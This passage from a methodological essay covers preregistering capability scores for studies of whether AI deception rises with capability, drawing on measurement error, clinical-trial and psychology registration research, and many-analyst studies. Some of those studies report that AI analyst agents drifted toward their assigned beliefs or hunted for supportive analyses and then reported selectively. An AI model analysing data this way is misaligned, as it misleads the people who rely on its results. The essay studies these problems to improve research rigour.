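| Fixed best guess | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Random draw | 1.40 | 2.00 |

Regression calibration resembles a fixed guess, which must not use the outcome, so a team can apply it and still keep the outcome away from the scores. Plausible values resemble random draws, which need the outcome. Zhu's version of plausible values corresponds to the cell with the slope of 1.40.

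Using the outcome in the draws need not bias the result towards a trend. Suppose one of the bargaining team's twenty models has a very uncertain index score, and deception rises with capability among the other nineteen. If the uncertain model deceives often, it is probably more capable than its score alone would indicate, so its draws should be higher. If the other models showed no clear trend, its draws should hardly change. The team can write this rule into its plan and apply it whatever the data are. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the rule is part of the analysis choices, φ, which stay fixed even though the calculation uses the outcome data, y.

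Choosing the measure by its result makes φ depend on y. Trying three treatments of error and presenting the most impressive one as the plan does the same. Zhu could have registered draws that used price, but switching to them after seeing the rates would have meant choosing with knowledge of the result.

A team can check its procedure by running all of it, including the draws, on shuffled outcomes. If the correction is sound, about 5% of these runs will show a significant trend.

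The frozen table should keep the original scores and their standard errors, and the correction should be in the registered script. The draws should never go back into the table as capability scores, because they contain information about deception and would make another study of deception circular.

### What a null result can mean

Simple random error can hide a trend but, unlike contamination, doesn't create one. If deception is unrelated to capability, a noisy frozen score will still give a false positive only about 5% of the time. If the two are related, the noise makes the study more likely to miss the relationship. With 20 models and a true correlation of 0.50, the chance of a significant result is about 60% with perfect scores, 50% with a reliability of 0.8 and 40% with a reliability of 0.6. With a reliability of 0.6, the team would need about 34 models to get back to 60%. Calibration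 can't restore the lost power. When every model has the same reliability, it only rescales the axis, which corrects the slope but leaves the correlation and its p-value unchanged.

Ignoring the outcome when preparing a predictor can produce a misleading null result. Sterne and colleagues describe an example from QRISK, a British tool for predicting heart disease. Its first published model showed no relation between cholesterol and cardiovascular risk, although the patients with complete records showed a clear one. About 70% of the values for one type of cholesterol were missing, and the developers had filled them in without using the disease outcome. They had also calculated a ratio from the filled-in values, which produced some extreme results. A revised procedure recovered the expected relation.

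Something similar could have happened in the price study. Under the registered plausible values, removing the six suspect anchors lowered the yearly fall by only 0.17, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.67. That interval contains the drops of 0.40 and 0.51 that the other treatments gave, so the registered analysis couldn't rule out a large effect. Taken alone, its small estimate could have been mistaken for evidence that the anchors hardly mattered.

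Measurement error creates false findings when a team uses capability as a control. Suppose a safety score and success on a task each correlate at 0.7 with true capability and have no other connection. Adjusting for true capability would reduce the correlation between them to zero. Adjusting for a measure with a reliability of 0.8 leaves a correlation of 0.16, and a reliability of 0.5 leaves 0.32, because a noisy measure removes only part of capability's influence. *Random measurement error* (Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues, 2018) found that in studies of heart disease risk factors, random error in the exposure or the control could make the estimated relation too weak or too strong. A null result after adjustment therefore can't be interpreted in the same way as a null result in a simple trend.

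When a team finds no trend on a fixed capability measure and reports how large a trend it could have missed, it should allow for error in the scores. The bargaining team's correlation with the index was 0.18, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.58. If the index has a reliability of 0.8, dividing both limits by √0.8 widens the interval to between −0.32 and 0.64. With a reliability of 0.5, the upper limit would be 0.81. The team can say that it found no clear trend, but not that deception is unrelated to capability.

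## What medicine and psychology show about registration

Researchers have registered plans for only a few capability comparisons, too few to show whether fixing choices early changes results. Medicine and psychology have far more registered studies, and researchers in both fields have compared them with unregistered ones. Most of that research concerns freedom to choose the outcome, but freedom to choose the predictor inflates false positives in the same way.

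### Heart trials before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. They counted a trial as positive if the treatment significantly improved the primary outcome. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) were positive, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

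Registration began at the same time. None of the earlier trials had been registered with ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, before publication, and all of the later ones had. The registry requires researchers to declare their primary and secondary outcomes. Before it existed, they could measure many outcomes and present the most favourable as the main result. Of the 30 earlier papers, 7 did not specify a primary outcome.

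Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to make those measures primary after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials could have reported a success, depending on how many of the 12 had also succeeded on their original primary outcome. That is 48% to 56%, close to the 57% rate among the earlier trials. Nobody knows how many researchers would have made the switch.

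The fall from 57% to 8% can't be credited to registration alone. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives. For example, researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparisons probably don't explain it. But ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

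Many of the later trials probably registered after they had begun. The study counts a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. A late entry can still constrain researchers who have not seen the results, but it is weaker evidence than a plan registered at the start.

### Registered Reports and ordinary preregistration

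Psychologists have compared registered and unregistered papers from the same period, which removes some of these problems. Many of the registered papers are Registered Reports. In this format, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers do what they planned. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and reports that more than 300 journals have adopted it. A parapsychology journal had tried a similar system in the 1970s, and Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, found what they call circumstantial evidence that the system reduced questionable research practices.

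In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 standard psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the standard papers.

In *Preregistration in practice*, Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) left out Registered Reports and compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics from the same years. They found almost no difference. They also describe a comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz that included both Registered Reports and ordinary preregistered studies and found an intermediate difference.

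| Comparison | Kind of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration | 69% | 68% |

The most obvious explanation for this pattern is selective publication. A Registered Report commits the journal as well as the researchers, while ordinary preregistration leaves the journal free to reject a disappointing result and the researchers free not to submit it. Suppose half of all preregistered studies support their hypotheses. If all of those are published but only 45% of the others are, 69% of the published studies will be positive. A team that fixes its capability scores in advance is in the same position, because a journal can still reject its study if it finds no trend with capability.

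The studies also counted results differently. Scheel and colleagues looked only at the first hypothesis and counted partial support as positive, while van den Akker and colleagues tried to include every hypothesis. This probably explains part of the gap between their figures for unregistered papers, 96% and 68%. Authors may also choose Registered Reports for replications or risky ideas, which are more likely to fail.

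The finding of no difference is imprecise. If the unregistered rate is taken as 68%, the 99% interval allows a preregistered rate from about 55% to 79%, so preregistration could have prevented a fair number of false positives without the study detecting it. The preregistered studies were also larger, with a median sample of 216 compared with 116, and larger studies detect more real effects. But adjusting for sample size did not reveal a difference. Van den Akker and colleagues add that researchers who preregister may be more careful to begin with, so neither a difference nor the lack of one would establish what registration does.

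### Outcomes that changed after registration

A registered plan can constrain a study only if someone compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They took each trial's planned outcomes from a protocol or registry entry dated before the trial began, and accepted any change disclosed in the paper.

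Fifty-eight of the 67 trials had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without labelling them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of earlier research in which eight studies had checked whether outcome switching favoured statistically significant results. It did in half of the trials. Some of the discrepancies in the 67 trials may still be careless reporting that favoured no particular result.

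The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two of the five journals rejected every letter. All five had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare changes, but some editors disagreed in their replies. One journal suggested that switching was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

Checking each trial took between one and seven hours, partly because papers and registry entries described the same outcome in different words. A frozen table of capability scores is easier to check, because a reader can recompute the hash in seconds and then see whether the measure in the abstract is the plan's primary measure. But the COMPare results suggest that authors and editors often won't do this check.

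### Finishing the design before seeing the outcome

Three older practices come closer to fixing a predictor in advance. The first comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, who argued that researchers should design an observational study as they would a randomised trial, choosing the groups to compare, the background variables to balance and how to match people before they see any outcome data. If the matched groups still differ in age, the researchers can match again as often as they like, because they can't steer towards a result they haven't seen. Similarly, a team can compare benchmarks for coverage and ceiling effects as often as it likes before it opens the deception data.

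Physicists use blind analysis to hide the result from themselves until they have settled every correction. One method adds a secret number to the quantity they are measuring, and another masks the part of the data where a new particle would appear. A team comparing AI models by capability has to scramble which deception rate belongs to which model instead, because adding the same number to every rate would leave their correlation with capability unchanged.

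In clinical trials, staff check and correct the patient records, then lock the database so that nobody can edit it. In a blinded trial, the statisticians learn which patients received the treatment only after the lock. A frozen score table resembles the locked database, but treatment codes are random and secret, whereas people who work with language models already know roughly which ones are most capable. Since a capability study can't hide the predictor, the team has to hide the outcome instead.

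### How far defensible choices spread results

Many-analyst studies measure how much choice these practices leave by giving independent analysts the same data and question and comparing their answers. In the best-known example, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93). Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant effect.

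In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave this dataset and two others to AI agents built on four language models. They specified the quantity to estimate, and a separate AI auditor rejected a third of the 4,946 analyses as unsound. The remaining analyses still reached conflicting conclusions.

The conclusions also depended on the agents' instructions. The share of agents that found support for the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between those told to doubt it and those told to maximise the evidence for it. These figures overstate how much neutral analysts would disagree, because two of the five sets of instructions told the agents to search for supportive analyses. Agents told only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible differed modestly.

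In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) traced the choices behind 207 of the agents' analyses of the referee data, all produced by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could use 204 of these, and added the scripts of 19 human teams from the original study. Language models extracted each decision from the code, merged different descriptions of the same action, and grouped incompatible actions into forks. This produced 317 forks, but repeating the final grouping on the same input gave between about 281 and 317.

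Most forks affected only a few analyses. To find the important ones, Balaji and colleagues calculated the effective number of options at each fork:

effective options = 1 / Σpᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of analyses that took option i, and never reaching the fork counts as an option. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. Seventeen forks had a value above 1.5 and were reached by at least a quarter of the analyses.

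The researchers then estimated how closely each fork was related to the agents' verdicts on whether the hypothesis held. Together, the 36 forks suitable for this analysis accounted for 49% of the variation in verdicts. The method for calculating standard errors accounted for the most, about 11 percentage points. The nearest parallels to choosing a capability measure are three choices about the predictor, the players' skin-tone ratings. Together they accounted for another 10 points: what to do with missing ratings, whether to divide the scale into groups, and how to treat the middle category.

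Those shares are rough. The agents made their own choices at each fork, so a fork may correlate with the verdict only because it correlates with another fork. The forks accounted for 49% of the variation in the analyses used for the fit, but 29% in analyses left out of it.

Published descriptions also omit many of the choices. The written reports alone revealed about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. This is a strong reason to register the analysis script along with the written plan.

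Balaji and colleagues built a viewer that shows how much each choice in an analysis affects the result but hides which options strengthen or weaken it. Anyone who uses it to plan an analysis has to judge the options on their merits, much as Rubin's rule requires.

Another experiment shows how beliefs can guide an analysis even when the analyst isn't told to look for support for them. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, with all the earlier results in view, and then chose one of the 100 models as its answer.

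Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results diverged over the next nine rounds and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. On immigration, the final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real link. Reviewers would have caught few of these analyses. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked.

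Beliefs alone had a large effect in the study by Miao and colleagues but a modest one in the study by Bertran and colleagues. The difference may come from the design, since Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 models and pick one. A search of that size takes an agent only about 15 minutes and costs $1.68.

A similar gap remained when Miao and colleagues told all the agents in advance exactly which quantity to estimate. A team that fixes its capability measure but leaves open the list of models, the outcome score or the statistical test could run into the same problem.

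### A poor measure stays poor

Critics including Aba Szollosi and Berna Devezer argue that registration receives too much credit. It shows when researchers made a choice, but doesn't show whether their theory is sound or their measure fits it. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* similarly calls preregistration and other reforms necessary but insufficient. Even if every finding in psychology could be replicated, the findings might not add up to cumulative knowledge.

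In a registered AI study, *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary*, İşcan (2026) tested whether a model writes better code when it is instructed to try to refute its own ideas, as the philosopher Karl Popper recommended for science. İşcan committed the hypotheses to a public repository before collecting the data, including a predicted gain of 5 percentage points. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 already solved 95.1% of the problems without the instructions, so the largest possible gain was 4.9 points and the prediction could not have succeeded on this benchmark.

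A second test was informative because it used a much smaller model, whose scores were far from the ceiling. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 34.8% of the problems without the instructions and 56.7% with them. It also solved 56.7% when İşcan kept only the section headings and deleted the procedure beneath them, so the Popperian method itself added nothing measurable.

The objection is correct, so registration needs a separate check that the measure suits the claim. Teams can do this before they register, using capability scores alone. Registration still makes a poor choice of measure harder to hide, because a team can't quietly replace a measure that fails to show the expected trend.

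Devezer and her co-authors also argue that valid statistics do not require preregistration. A team that reports every capability measure it considered can correct for the choice afterwards, for instance with a permutation test. But without a registered plan to check the list against, readers have to trust that it is complete.

### Plans that fail to constrain

Some registered plans are too vague to rule anything out, and researchers depart from others without saying so. Protzko and colleagues (2023), a well-known paper on the benefits of good research practice, had this problem itself. It reported attempts to replicate 16 recent findings from studies that had used preregistration, large samples and open methods. According to the Amsterdam psychology magazine Spiegeloog, 86% of the replications found a significant effect in the expected direction, and the effects were on average 97% as large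 as the originals. Critics disputed the method used to calculate the replication rate.

*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The paper had said its analyses were preregistered, but those supporting its main claim about replicability were not. Even if they had been, the paper could not have shown the effect of registration alone, because the original studies combined registration with several other practices.

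Departures from registered plans are a reason to check registrations rather than abandon them. Goldacre and colleagues could identify 365 undeclared outcomes only because the trials had dated records. Van den Akker and colleagues give an example of handling a deviation openly. After registering, they decided to leave out predictions of no effect because their method for unregistered papers could not identify them. They reported the result with and without these predictions, and the estimated difference hardly changed.

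### Exploration and speed

Some researchers worry that registration discourages exploration, though even Registered Reports allow authors to add exploratory analyses. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared Registered Reports with standard papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. But they could only rate papers that had been written, so the study can't show whether the format discouraged anyone from pursuing an unusual idea.

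Anders Søgaard and his co-authors discussed both sides of preregistration for language research in 2023. They said it might push the field towards confirming hypotheses, and that researchers might use public plans to claim ideas they had not yet tested. The first concern is reasonable, because researchers often don't know what a new model can do until they have tried it. But freezing a capability measure is a narrower commitment. A team can explore a new behaviour for as long as it likes and register a plan only when it wants to claim that the behaviour rises or falls with capability.

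Delay is a greater problem for Registered Reports than for ordinary preregistration. The preregistered papers that van den Akker and colleagues studied spent an average of 258 days in review. If a journal took even a third of that time to review a plan, the Artificial Analysis index could change version before the study began. A team that uses ordinary preregistration can post its score table and script to a registry on the day it finishes them, but it gives up the journal's promise to publish.
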